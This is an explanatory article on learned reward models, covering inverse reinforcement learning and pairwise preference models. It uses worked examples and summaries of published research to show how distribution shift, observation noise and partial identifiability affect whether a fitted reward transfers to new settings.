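# Testing learned reward models on new and noisier data

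## What is a learned reward model, and why test it on data unlike its training data?

A learned reward model is a function that scores behaviour and is estimated from data, such as an expert's actions or people's choices, rather than written by hand. Engineers use these models to train robots and language models, and researchers use them to predict what people will do, such as which route a taxi driver will take. The data always come from particular conditions, such as certain roads, certain sensors, or certain people answering certain questions. Testing a reward model on new or noisier data checks whether it still produces good behaviour or accurate predictions when those conditions change.

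The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. For someone driving across a city, the *state* is everything that affects what happens next, such as the car's location and the traffic. An *action* is a choice, such as turning left. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions based on what the driver has observed. If the driver loses 1 point for each minute on the road and 5 for each toll, those losses make up the *reward*. The *return* of a policy is the total reward from following it, averaged over chance events like red lights. A 30-minute trip with one toll has a return of −35 and a 40-minute trip without tolls has a return of −40, so this driver takes the toll route.

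An onlooker sees the turns but not the 5. Recovering numbers like that one from data is the job of reward learning.

### Two ways to fit a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an agent's reward from its behaviour. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as modelling another agent's preferences from what that agent does, so the designer doesn't have to specify a reward by hand. The observed agent is called the *expert*, though it need not be perfect, and the objective it pursues is the *true reward*. Most methods assume that the expert's policy is the best one for the true reward, or nearly so, and search for a reward that fits this assumption.

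In the city, a driver who takes a toll road to save 10 minutes values the toll at no more than 10 minutes. If the same driver refuses a toll road the next day that would save only 4 minutes, they value the toll at no less than 4 minutes. Practical methods make this kind of inference with many features at once. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop, which is to guess a weight for each feature (speed limits, stop signs), find the best policy under those weights, adjust the weights, and repeat until they settle. One family of methods picks the weights under which the expert's return exceeds that of every policy tried so far by the widest margin. The resulting reward, which is then held fixed, is called the *fitted reward*. Several different rewards usually fit the same behaviour, a problem that Arora and Doshi trace to Andrew Ng and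 Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

The other way is to ask people to choose. Show a passenger recordings of two trips, A and B, ask which was better, and do this many times. The standard model for such data, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each option a score r and ties the chance of a choice to the gap between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

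If A and B have equal scores, A has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 point raises that chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 points raises it to 88%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make people's actual choices as probable as possible. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) took a similar approach, using people's choices between short clips of an agent's behaviour, and developers now use similar reward models to tune language models.

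The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score does not change its predictions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that we should not read a raw score as an absolute amount of value, and that we should base our trust in the model on its predictions for unseen pairs and the behaviour it leads to. The formula also cannot represent some preferences. If people mostly prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no three scores can reproduce those preferences.

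Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the fit in such a case is the closest available match to people's choice frequencies, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. A pair that nobody compared has no weight. So a preference model, like a reward fitted to one driver's habits, depends on the situations that supplied its data, and any score it gives elsewhere is an extrapolation.

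### The case for learning a reward and not only a policy

Behaviour cloning is a simpler alternative that trains a model to output the action the expert took in each state, without using a reward. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate its weaknesses with city driving. A cloned policy may reproduce the expert's right turn at a particular intersection but be no use at an intersection the expert never visited. Errors also compound, because one wrong turn puts the car on an unfamiliar street, where another wrong turn is more likely.

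A reward, on the other hand, can still apply after the change. If a bridge closes, the driver still minds each minute and each toll as much as before. Anyone who has the fitted reward and the new map can search for a new best policy, which is called *re-optimisation*. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Arora and Doshi relay Russell's argument that even a slight change in the environment, such as a different amount of noise in where actions lead, can make a learned policy unusable without changing the reward.

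This argument assumes that the fitted reward is close to the true one in the respects that matter under the new conditions, and that someone can compute a good policy for those conditions. Either assumption can fail, so the claim that learned rewards work better than copied policies needs testing. The results so far are more mixed than the argument suggests.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared cloning an expert's behaviour with learning a reward and optimising a new policy for it in each environment. They used randomly generated decision problems with 20 states and 5 actions. Each method learned from 100 expert demonstrations and was then tested on 1,000 new sets of dynamics (rules for where actions lead). The score was the worst *regret* across those 1,000 cases, multiplied by 100, where regret is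 the true return lost by using a given policy instead of the best one available. Cloning from a single training environment scored 15.05, and a reward learned in a single environment scored worse, at 18.18. When the demonstrations came from ten environments that differed evenly from one another, the learned rewards scored about 3.

Much of this apparent advantage for learned rewards comes from variety in the data. An imitation method built to learn one policy from varied environments scored 4.91 with no re-optimisation. When the ten environments differed unevenly, a reward fitted by cycling through them scored 19.59, hardly better than cloning's 20.01. A better way of choosing which environment to demonstrate in lowered that to 12.63.

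### What can shift

A *distribution shift* is a mismatch between the process that generated the data at the *source*, where the reward was fitted, and the process at the *target*, where the test takes place. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, make this precise by splitting one step of interaction into factors. With s for the state, o for the observation, a for the action, s′ for the next state and r for the reward:

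p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

The vertical bar means "given". A shift has occurred if at least one of the factors has changed in situations that come up. Four kinds of shift matter here.

| Kind of shift | What changes | In the city |
|---|---|---|
| Starting states | p(s) at the start | Trips begin in a different suburb |
| Dynamics | p(s′ \| s, a) | Ice makes the car skid where it used to turn |
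| Reward mechanism | p(r \| s, a, s′) | An employer starts paying the tolls |
| Observation mechanism | p(o \| s) | Fog makes road signs hard to read |

The remaining factor, p(a | s, o), is the policy itself. Wibowo and colleagues also count a change in this factor as a shift, for instance when coarser rounding in the hardware alters the actions a given policy produces. But that is a fault of execution and has little to do with the reward.

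New starting states are the mildest of these shifts for a fitted reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that, within its framework, transfer to new starting states is automatic, but no standard method can guarantee transfer to arbitrary new dynamics. A follow-up, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), shows that transfer still isn't guaranteed when the change in dynamics is small. If the reward mechanism itself changes, a fitted reward can fail even if it fit the original goal well. For example, if an employer starts paying the tolls, a fitted reward that still subtracts 5 points for each one will lead to bad choices, but this isn't evidence of a poor fit because the reward was never meant to describe the new goal.

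### Why raise the noise in steps

*Observation noise* is random error between the state of the world and what someone senses or records. In the table's terms, it is a change in the observation mechanism. It is convenient for testing because the goal stays the same, so the true reward at the target is the one the expert was already pursuing. The best behaviour may well change, though, because a driver who cannot trust the signs ought to drive differently, and this gives the test something to detect. Noise can also be measured numerically, so a tester can start at the source's own noise level, where nothing has shifted, and increase it while watching for the point at which the fitted reward starts to give bad results. New road layouts have no such numerical scale. Wibowo and colleagues caution that benchmark labels like "easy" and "hard" describe particular set-ups and do not form a common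 scale.

Small amounts of noise can also greatly reduce a policy's performance. In one test from the benchmark *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a policy makes a simulated two-legged robot run. Wibowo and colleagues tabulate the results for a policy trained without noise. Its return was 5,751 with clean observations. Adding random errors with a standard deviation of 0.10 to its observations reduced the return by 84%, to 901, and errors of 0.15 reduced it by 89%, to 616. Errors of the same nominal sizes in the robot's actions reduced the return by 34% and 47%, though the same amount of noise may not be equally severe in observations and actions.

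Those figures are for a fixed policy, so they do not show whether re-optimising a fitted reward with the noise taken into account would have recovered the lost return. Research on robustness has often overlooked this kind of shift. Wibowo and colleagues mapped selected studies by the kind of change each one tested, and none of those studies changed the observation mechanism.

### A small example to calculate with

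A decision simple enough to work out by hand illustrates the whole problem. An item is good or bad with equal probability. A sensor reads "good" or "bad" and is wrong with probability ε, the *noise level*, which is below one half. The agent sees the reading and either takes the item or leaves it. Taking a good item gains 1, taking a bad one loses c, and leaving it gives 0. The state is the item's quality, the observation is the reading, and the only unknown number in the reward is c.

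Suppose the reading is "good". Since good and bad items are equally common, the item really is good with probability 1 − ε and bad with probability ε. Taking it is worth (1 − ε) − εc on average, which is above zero, and so better than leaving it, when

c < (1 − ε)/ε.

Now suppose the reading is "bad". The item is good with probability only ε, so taking it is worth ε − (1 − ε)c, and leaving it is better when

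c > ε/(1 − ε).

If c lies between the two limits, the best policy is to take an item when the sensor reads "good" and leave it when it reads "bad". Below the lower limit, it is best to take everything, because bad items do so little harm. Above the upper limit, it is best to leave everything, because even a "good" reading doesn't make a bad item unlikely enough.

The expert has c = 3 and works at ε = 0.1. It follows the sensor because c lies between the limits, 1/9 and 9. Each item it takes brings 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 on average, and half the readings are "good", so the average return is 0.3 per item. Leaving every item would return 0, and taking every item would return −1 per item on average.

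The share of "good" readings is one half at every noise level, because the sensor misreads as many good items as bad ones. Someone who saw only the readings couldn't tell that the sensor had got worse. Wibowo and colleagues make the same point with a camera whose image flips left and right just as the starting positions swap sides. The observations look unchanged, although two parts of the process have shifted.

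If ε rises to 0.3, the upper limit on c drops to 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. The expert's c of 3 is now above the limit, so the best policy for the expert's reward is to leave every item, for a return of 0. A copy of the expert's old policy still takes items after "good" readings and loses 0.1 per item on average. Someone who had fitted c = 3 could redo the calculation with the new ε and stop taking items, but someone who had fitted c = 2 would find it still below the limit, keep taking items after "good" readings, and lose the same 0.1 per item.

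## Whose observations are noisy, and what does the noise do to the fitted reward?

In the sorting example, the expert's sensor was noisy, and whoever fitted the reward knew how often it was wrong. These facts are rarely so clear in real projects. Researchers may use "noisy observations" to mean that the expert sees the world poorly, that the people recording the expert see the expert poorly, or that the agent that later acts on the fitted reward has poor sensors. The noise has a different effect in each case, and a test on new data measures something different.

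| Who sees through noise | What the noise changes | What a transfer test then shows |
|---|---|---|
| The expert | The expert's behaviour | Whether the fit separated the expert's goals from the limits of the expert's senses |
| The recorder | The data, but not the expert's behaviour | How much recording error got into the reward |
| The agent that uses the reward | The best policy for that agent, and the return it can reach | Whether the reward and the planning together cope with worse sensors |

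The data alone may not reveal which case applies. Suppose the expert from the example, with a sensor that errs 10% of the time, sorts a long run of items while someone logs each item's true quality. On average, the log shows the expert taking 90% of the good items and 10% of the bad ones. Suppose a second expert sees quality perfectly and takes only good items, but the person keeping the log misjudges one item in ten. This log also shows the expert taking 90% of the items logged as good and 10% of those logged as bad.

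The two logs match, but they support different conclusions about c, the loss from taking a bad item. The first implies that c is between 1/9 and 9, the range in which following the sensor is the best policy. The second implies only that c is above zero, because anyone who can see that an item is bad will leave it if taking it causes any loss.

Ignoring the noise gives yet another answer. Many IRL methods allow for imperfect experts by assuming that better actions are more likely, much as the Bradley–Terry formula does for pairwise choices. If the options in the log are "take" and "leave", odds of 9 to 1 in favour of taking a good item imply that taking it scores 2.2 points more than leaving it, and odds of 9 to 1 against taking a bad item imply that taking it scores 2.2 points less. A bad item therefore seems to lose as much as a good one gains, so the fitted c is 1. It would be 1 whether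 the expert's own c were 2, 3 or 8, because it depends on the error rate and not on the expert's goals. At ε = 0.3, an agent that re-optimised with c = 1 would lose 0.1 per item, just as the one with c = 2 did.

### An expert with noisy senses

The standard model of a decision-maker who can't see the whole state is the *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). It has states, actions, dynamics and a reward, plus the probability of each observation in each state. The decision-maker keeps a *belief* (a probability for every possible state), updates it after each observation, and uses it to choose actions.

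In the sorting example, the belief is b, the probability that the item is good. It starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.9 after a "good" reading when ε = 0.1. A second, independent "good" reading would raise it to about 0.99, and a "bad" one would return it to 0.5. The expected reward for taking the item is b − (1 − b)c, which is positive when b is greater than c/(1 + c), or 0.75 for c = 3. The sensor doesn't affect this threshold, but it does affect which beliefs the expert reaches. At ε = 0.3, a "good" reading raises the belief only to 0.7, so an expert with the same goals no longer takes the item after one such reading.

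Fitting a reward to an expert who cannot fully observe the state requires a model of what the expert could observe. The usual fitting loop still applies in principle, but the best policy now chooses actions based on beliefs about the state, and finding such a policy is intractable in general. Shahryari and Doshi (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations*, name Choi and Kim's *Inverse reinforcement learning in partially observable environments* (2011) as the work that tried to drop the assumption that the expert observes everything.

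Human movement is one area where researchers have made this practical. Control engineers call the problem *inverse optimal control* and speak of minimising costs rather than maximising rewards. Movements vary more when people drive their muscles harder, and people sense larger stimuli less precisely. Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021) built a fitting method around this *signal-dependent* noise in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics of the Human Sensorimotor System*.

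An experimenter can track a subject's hand but can't see what the subject sensed. So for each candidate set of costs, the method computes the best way for the subject to estimate the hand's state and move it. It then follows the recorded movement step by step, keeping a probability distribution over what the subject believes, and uses that distribution to calculate how probable the movement was. The method picks the costs that make the recorded movements most probable.

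Schultheis and colleagues fitted costs to simulated reaching movements, for which they knew the true costs of effort and of still moving or accelerating at the end. With 100 reaches per fit, the root-mean-square error in the logarithm of the costs was 0.027. It rose to 1.766 when they left signal-dependent noise out of the fitting model. If these are natural logarithms, the fitted costs were off by about 3% in the first case and by a factor of nearly six in the second. A model with constant noise of the right average size had an error of 0.702, or a factor of about two. Its costs were still wrong because they compensated for the difference between constant and signal-dependent noise.

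The method also came close to the true costs on 2,000 randomly generated control problems, and it gave similar results on reaching when the experimenter saw only the hand's position. On a monkey's real reaches, the fitted costs produced simulated movements that looked like the recordings, though nobody knows the monkey's true costs. In all these tests, the experimenters supplied the dynamics and the noise characteristics and fitted only the costs, so the 0.027 reflects the method's performance when that information is right.

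People's expectations can also make their costs harder to infer. In *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors*, Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024) infer a person's perceptual uncertainty, prior beliefs and costs together, and warn that the beliefs and costs can be hard to tell apart. For example, someone whose throws keep falling short may dislike effort or expect targets to be near.

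The sorting example shows how complete this confusion can be. If the expert believes that a fraction p of items are good, then a "good" reading is worth acting on when

c · (1 − p)/p < (1 − ε)/ε.

An expert with c = 3 who thinks half the items are good makes the same choices as an expert with c = 1 who thinks a quarter of them are good. The same holds after "bad" readings and at every noise level, so we cannot tell the two experts apart from these choices, however many we observe.

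The confusion doesn't affect predictions of what the expert will do at a new noise level, since both descriptions give the same predictions, but it can make an agent that uses the fitted reward behave badly. Suppose half the items are good, and the expert has c = 1 but is too pessimistic about the proportion of good items. If we fit the reward assuming that the expert knows the true proportion, we will recover c = 3. At ε = 0.3, an agent with c = 3 leaves every item and gets no reward, while following the sensor would have given an average reward of 0.2 per item under the expert's real goals.

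Schultheis and colleagues fitted costs under one set of noise characteristics at a time, so their results don't show whether a person's fitted costs stay the same as their view gets worse. A direct test would be to fit the costs while the target is easy to see, then use them to predict behaviour as the target gets harder to see. In the sorting example, an expert with c = 3 should stop taking items once ε passes 0.25, because a "good" reading then no longer raises the belief above 0.75. If the expert stopped at 0.2 instead, either c is 4 or the expert has misjudged the sensor.

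### Slips in the expert's actions

Errors can also enter after the expert has decided what to do, when a hand slips or attention wanders. The resulting data are often called noisy demonstrations too, even though the errors don't come from a sensor.

A bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, *Investigating the Extent to which Inverse Reinforcement Learning can Learn Rewards* (Perdikis, 2023), shows how much the pattern of such errors matters. Perdikis simulated an expert walking across a five-by-five grid to a goal in the opposite corner. Each fit used 200 walks and *maximum entropy* IRL, a popular method that matches how often the expert encounters each feature and otherwise assumes as little as possible about the paths. Perdikis added errors to the walks in three ways and ran each test 100 times.

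In one version, every step had some chance of being random. The fitted reward differed from the one fitted to clean walks by as much as 120%, but a policy optimised for it kept reaching the goal until the chance of a random step was very high. Two of the 100 runs failed at 70%, and seventeen failed at 80%. In another version, some walks were badly flawed and the rest were perfect. Even when 80% of the walks were flawed, the reward changed by only a little over 60% and the agent always reached the goal.

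The damaging errors were those shared by every walk. Perdikis randomly distorted the expert's policy once and then generated all 200 walks from it, so every walk reflected the same distortions in the same squares. The fitted reward changed by only about 35% at most, but some runs failed to reach the goal even at the lowest setting, where each policy entry had a 5% chance of being distorted.

Independent slips largely average out over 200 walks, but a fitting method can't distinguish a shared habit from a preference. The distance between two rewards also poorly predicted which one still worked. Perdikis tested each reward in the grid where it was fitted, so these failures occurred without any shift, which is the easiest case.

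### A clear-sighted expert, badly recorded

When the recorder is the one with the noisy sensor, the expert's behaviour is fine and the data misrepresent it. The error this causes has a predictable direction. Suppose a driver notices that the car is a distance x off the centre of its lane and makes a correction a. The driver's cost is (x − a)² for the remaining error plus r·a² for the effort, so the best correction is

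a = x/(1 + r).

With r = 1, the driver corrects half of every deviation. Now suppose the recorder measures a exactly but measures x with a random error whose standard deviation is half that of x itself. The variance of the error is then a quarter of the variance of x. Fitting a straight line to the recorded pairs by least squares gives an average slope of

0.5 × 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.4.

The slope shrinks to 0.8 of its true size, an effect known as *attenuation*. Part of the recorded variation in x is measurement error that the driver never responded to, so the driver seems to respond less than they do. Setting 1/(1 + r) equal to the shrunken slope of 0.4 gives r = 1.5 instead of the true value of 1, so the driver appears to mind effort 50% more than they do. More data does not help, because it only makes the estimate of 0.4 more precise. Independent errors in the recorded corrections, by contrast,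 would scatter the points without biasing the slope.

A test could easily miss this error, because an effort cost that is 50% too high makes the agent's behaviour only 4% worse. With clean sensors and r = 1.5, the agent corrects 0.4 of each deviation, which gives a cost of 0.52x² under the driver's true reward, compared with 0.50x² for the driver's own policy.

If the size of the recording error is known, it can be subtracted. Suppose x has a variance of 1 and calibration has shown that the sensor adds 0.25. The recorded positions then have a variance of 1.25, and subtracting the sensor's 0.25 gives back a slope of 0.5. Wang, Ringh and Zhang (2026), in *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems*, apply the same idea much more generally. They cite an earlier result that a common way of fitting costs is *inconsistent* on noisy data, meaning that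 its estimates need not approach the true costs even with unlimited data. They use the known noise distribution and dynamics to correct the averages of many powers and products of the recorded states and actions. They then look for a cost under which the corrected averages satisfy the conditions for optimal behaviour.

The test used a simulated temperature controller at three noise levels, with standard deviations of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. More noise meant larger errors, but with 512 recorded trajectories the average error in the cost coefficients, scaled to form a vector of length 1, fell to about 0.02 at all three levels. More data helped little beyond that, because most of the remaining error came from the method's polynomial approximations.

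The method needs a noise distribution that someone has already measured and an expert who sees the state exactly. The proof shows only that, in the limit, the expert's behaviour meets the conditions for optimality under the estimated cost, and it may also meet them under other costs.

Shahryari and Doshi work with much worse recordings. A hidden robot has to learn a patrolling robot's routine, often from sound alone. It can roughly judge the patroller's distance from the loudness, and changes in loudness give some indication of which way the patroller is moving. Shahryari and Doshi use *expectation-maximisation*, which alternates between two steps until the results settle. The first step combines the sounds with the behaviour predicted from the current reward to estimate how likely each possible path is. The second step refits the reward to these paths, weighted by how likely they are.

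We can apply a simplified version of this to the clear-sighted sorter's log. If we take the log at face value, the expert takes 10% of bad items. When an item the expert took is marked "bad", either the recorder misjudged a good item, which has a relative weight of 0.1 × 0.9, or the expert took a bad one, which has a weight of 0.9 × 0.1. These weights are equal, so we count the entry as half a good item and half a bad one. Recounting the whole log this way lowers the estimated share of bad items taken to about 6%. A second pass lowers it to about 4%, and further passes bring it towards the true value, zero.

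The same procedure would give the same answer on the matching log from the expert with the faulty sensor, but that answer would be wrong because this expert really did take 10% of the bad items. The correction works only if someone has already identified correctly whose observations are noisy.

In simulation, Shahryari and Doshi's method had a lower *inverse learning error* (the gap in true value between the learned policy and the expert's) than a simpler approach that picks the single likeliest state and action at each moment, and its advantage grew with the noise. They also tested it on physical robots, where the learner had 30 minutes to reach a goal without the patroller seeing it. Their method succeeded in 7 of 10 runs, the simpler approach in 4 of 10, and attacking at a random moment in 1 of 10. Chance could easily explain the difference between 7 and 4 (two-sided p of about 0.37 by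 Fisher's exact test), but is a less likely explanation for the difference between 7 and 1 (p of about 0.02). The physical runs therefore suggest that learning the patroller's routine works better than attacking at random, but they give little evidence on whether expectation-maximisation is worth using over the simpler approach.

Both of these methods require knowing how the recorder errs, which is often unknown. *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Learned Observation Model* (Arora, Doshi and Banerjee, 2022) introduces RIMEO, a method that estimates how the recorder errs along with the reward. It was designed for a robot arm that learns to sort onions by watching a person discard the blemished ones. Image-recognition software labels each moment of the video and gives each label a confidence score. RIMEO breaks the labels down into yes-or-no features, such as whether the onion is blemished,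 and uses the scores to estimate how reliable each feature is. It then fits the reward much as Shahryari and Doshi do.

On the human demonstrations, the policy that RIMEO learned chose the same action as the person in 96% of states. A cruder version, which estimated the recorder's errors by treating each observation as correct, reached about 70%. Adversarial IRL, a neural-network method with no model of recording noise, never exceeded 48%. Arora and colleagues suggest that adversarial IRL also had too little training data, so noise may not account for the whole gap. RIMEO also relies on errors in different features being independent, which may not hold when bad lighting, for example, makes several features unreliable at once.

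Adversarial IRL can be made more robust to noise, at least in part. In the master's thesis *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Noisy Observations*, Shrestha (2025) confirmed that noise in the demonstrations harms the method and combined the method with two techniques for inferring hidden information from sequences. In four standard simulated environments, the combination worked well for recovering the reward but less well for reproducing the expert's behaviour, so success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. One possible reason is that reproducing behaviour requires both a good reward and a policy that optimises it well, and the policy can fail even when the reward is good.

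### Information missing from the record

Sometimes the recorder leaves out a piece of information completely instead of blurring it. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Treatment A is best for patients with low blood pressure, who make up 25% of cases, and treatment B is best for the rest. The doctors know each patient's blood pressure and always choose correctly, but the dataset doesn't include blood pressure. Ordinary IRL would assign B the higher reward and treat a quarter of the decisions as mistakes.

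That conclusion would also transfer badly. An agent that optimises the fitted reward gives everyone B and is wrong for 25% of patients. In a hospital where 60% of patients have low blood pressure, it would be wrong for 60%.

The data can't rule out the other explanation, that the doctors made mistakes. The choice between the two depends on whether one trusts the doctors or the records more. Benac and colleagues trust the doctors and ask how much information would have to be missing for their decisions to look right. Their method first fits one reward to the whole dataset in the ordinary way and freezes it. It then adds a separate adjustment to the reward for each patient's trajectory and finds the smallest adjustments that make the recorded actions look close to optimal. They use the average size of these adjustments to measure how much information is missing.

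In simulations with known gaps, the measure behaves as it should. In one set of navigation tasks, where the expert knows something that the recorder doesn't, the average adjustment was 1.2 when one hidden yes-or-no fact determined a single turn, 1.1 when one hidden fact determined two turns, and 2.7 when two independent hidden facts determined a turn each. So the measure depended on the amount of hidden information rather than the number of decisions it affected. In a simulator of cancer treatment, the adjustment grew from 0.54 to 0.91 to 1.65 as Benac and colleagues hid more of the patient's state.

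They also applied the method to 1,684 real intensive-care stays of patients with low blood pressure. Ordinary IRL matched 63% of the clinicians' actions when it had all the recorded variables and 55% when it had only the time. The adjustments raised these figures to 89% and 90%, but their size was 5.6 with all the variables and 13.7 with only the time. The size was almost the same, at 13.6, when IRL had the time and variables with little predictive value.

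The 89% measures fit, since each adjustment is tailored to the actions it explains. A new patient has no such adjustment, so the figure doesn't measure how well the reward would predict a hospital's next decision. The 5.6 also depends on the assumption that clinicians choose almost optimally. If some of their decisions were ordinary mistakes, the method would count those as missing information too.

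### Noisy sensors in the agent that uses the reward

In the remaining case, the expert's and the recorder's observations were both clean, but the agent that receives the finished reward has noisier sensors. This noise can't damage the reward, which is already fixed, but it changes which policy is best and lowers the return that any policy can reach. In the sorting example, the best possible return falls to 0 at ε = 0.3 even when c = 3 is recovered exactly, and a tester who looked only at that drop might blame the reward.

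The agent also needs to know that its sensor has got worse. An agent that plans as though ε were still 0.1 loses as much as a copy of the old policy, even with a perfect reward. An agent with c = 4 and the right value of ε leaves every item, which is the best policy, even though its reward is wrong. To test the learned reward, the tester has to give the agent a correct description of its sensor and compare its policy with the best policy for the true reward under the same noise. Even then the comparison may reveal nothing about the reward, since in some control problems the best rule for acting on an estimate is the same at every noise level.

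In practice, more than one kind of noise is often present. When Arora and colleagues tested their onion-sorting policies, the simulated robot judged the onions through its own camera and image classifier, so its perception was imperfect, as were the recordings from which its reward was learned. With RIMEO's policy, the robot discarded 8 of the 12 blemished onions and one good onion. With the cruder noise model, it also discarded 8 blemished onions, but three good ones as well. These counts are too small to rank the two methods, and they don't show whether the robot missed four blemished onions under RIMEO's policy because of the reward or the camera. Rerunning the same policy with perfect labels for the onions would help separate the two.

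## Why can a reward that fits the data perfectly fail in a new setting?

In the sorting example, following the sensor at ε = 0.1 is the best policy for every c between 1/9 and 9, so any c in that range fits the expert's choices perfectly. Watching the expert sort more items wouldn't narrow the range, because every value in it predicts the same choices.

When the noise changes, these values of c no longer all lead to the same policy. At ε = 0.15, following the sensor is best only if c is between about 0.18 and 5.67, and at ε = 0.3 only if c is between about 0.43 and 2.33. The table shows the true return lost per item when the expert's c is 3, for three fits that are all perfect at ε = 0.1 and are each re-optimised with the correct noise level.

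| Fitted c | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.15 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1 (takes everything) |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 (follows the sensor) |
| 8 | 0 | 0.2 (leaves everything) | 0 |

The fit with c = 8 fails at the smaller shift but passes at the larger one, because leaving everything happens to be right at ε = 0.3. So a reward that works after a large change in noise may still fail after a smaller one.

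### The set of rewards that fit

The rewards consistent with a set of data form its *feasible set*. If this set has more than one member, the reward is only *partially identifiable*. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat each piece of data as a constraint, such as "this policy is optimal" or "trip A was at least as good as trip B". Each constraint rules out some rewards, and the feasible set contains those that satisfy every constraint.

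The feasible set here, the interval from 1/9 to 9, is small because the example fixes everything except c. If the values of taking a good item and of leaving an item were also unknown, the set would include a reward of zero for everything, because every policy, including the expert's, is optimal for that reward.

The size of the set also depends on how we assume the expert chooses. An expert who always picks the best action reveals only which action is best, but one who hesitates, picking the better action more often the better it is, also reveals how much better it is. Suppose a sorter with c = 3 follows the Bradley–Terry formula, comparing the average value of taking an item with 0 for leaving it. After a "good" reading, taking is worth 0.6, so the sorter takes the item 65% of the time. After a "bad" reading, taking is worth −2.6, and the sorter takes it 7% of the time. Working backwards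 from the 65% gives 0.9 − 0.1c = 0.6, so c = 3 exactly. This works only if the hesitation follows the formula. As the previous section showed, treating sensor errors as hesitation gives a fitted c of 1 whatever the true value is.

Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* works out the feasible set for the standard models of choice. Two of these models describe experts who don't always act optimally. A *Boltzmann-rational* expert picks actions with higher long-run value exponentially more often, and a *maximum causal entropy* expert balances reward against keeping its choices varied. Unlimited data from either expert determines the reward except for two kinds of change, which the next part describes. Neither kind alters how the reward ranks any two policies in the source environment, so the ambiguity is harmless until the setting changes.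 The feasible set is larger for an expert who always acts optimally. Even if the data show every optimal action, two rewards in the set can have the same best policies but rank the other policies differently.

### Two changes that behaviour cannot reveal

The first is *potential shaping*. It uses a *discount factor* γ, a number below 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step it is delayed. Give every state s any number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a as follows:

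R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The additions cancel along any route. The first step, from s₀ to s₁, adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second step adds γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), and discounting multiplies this by γ, so its −γΦ(s₁) cancels the first step's +γΦ(s₁). In the long run only −Φ(s₀) is left, which the agent can't affect because it doesn't choose where it starts. In the city, this is like paying drivers to enter a suburb and charging them slightly more when they leave, to offset the discounting, so that no driver gains or loses by going through it.

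The second change applies when the reward depends on where an action leads. Suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes. One reward gives 0 for the first outcome and 2 for the second, and another gives 1 for each. Both average 1, so an agent that maximises average reward treats the action the same way under either. Skalse and Abate call switching between such rewards *S′-redistribution*, because it moves reward between possible next states without altering the average. If the first outcome becomes 90% likely, the first reward averages 0.2 and the second still averages 1. An agent that could get 0.5 elsewhere would then avoid the action under the first reward and choose it under the second. S′-redistribution can also give any value to an outcome that never happens in the source environment.

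Their example of how badly this can go is a grid whose floor is slippery. An agent that tries to move right lands one square to the right, up-right or down-right, each a third of the time, and the other directions work the same way. A simple reward pays 1 for any landing to the right and −1 for any landing to the left. Here is another that no behaviour on this floor can tell apart from it:

- landing directly to the right pays −1, and diagonally to the right pays 2
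- landing directly to the left pays 1, and diagonally to the left pays −2
- landing directly above or below pays 0

Under the second reward, trying to move right averages (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1, trying to move left averages −1, and trying to move up or down averages 0, the same as under the first reward. But on a dry floor, where the agent always lands where it aims, it goes right under the first reward and left under the second.

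### How much a new environment can expose

Skalse and Abate prove that a learned reward is not guaranteed to transfer if the dynamics differ in even one state and redistributing the reward leaves the data unchanged. Redistribution leaves the data unchanged under all three standard models of choice.

They also measure how far apart the surviving rewards can be. To compute the distance between two rewards, they first remove shaping and redistribution, as defined by the target's dynamics, then scale each reward to length 1 and take half the straight-line distance between them. A distance of 0 means that the two rewards rank all policies identically at the target, and the maximum distance of 1 means that they rank them in exactly reverse order. By the theorem, whatever behaviour the expert shows, the feasible set contains pairs of rewards whose distance is 1 or as close to 1 as one likes.

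The distance is between the two most opposed rewards in the set, so a typical fitted reward need not be the reverse of the true one. But since the true reward can't be close to both, some reward that fits perfectly must lie at a distance of about 0.5 or more from it. A fitting method might never choose that reward. The theorem allows any function of state, action and next state, however strange, and Skalse and Abate note that the risk may be lower if the true reward is simple and the method looks for simple rewards.

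They prove the same two results for a change in the discount factor, provided that actions affect where the agent goes in at least one state. For example, a driver gets a reward of 1 for going straight to a destination and 0 for going through a park. Shaping then adds 90 for entering the park and subtracts 100 for leaving it. With γ = 0.9, the later penalty is discounted to 90, so the two cancel. With γ = 0.8, it is discounted to 80, so the detour appears to give a reward of 10 and beats the direct route.

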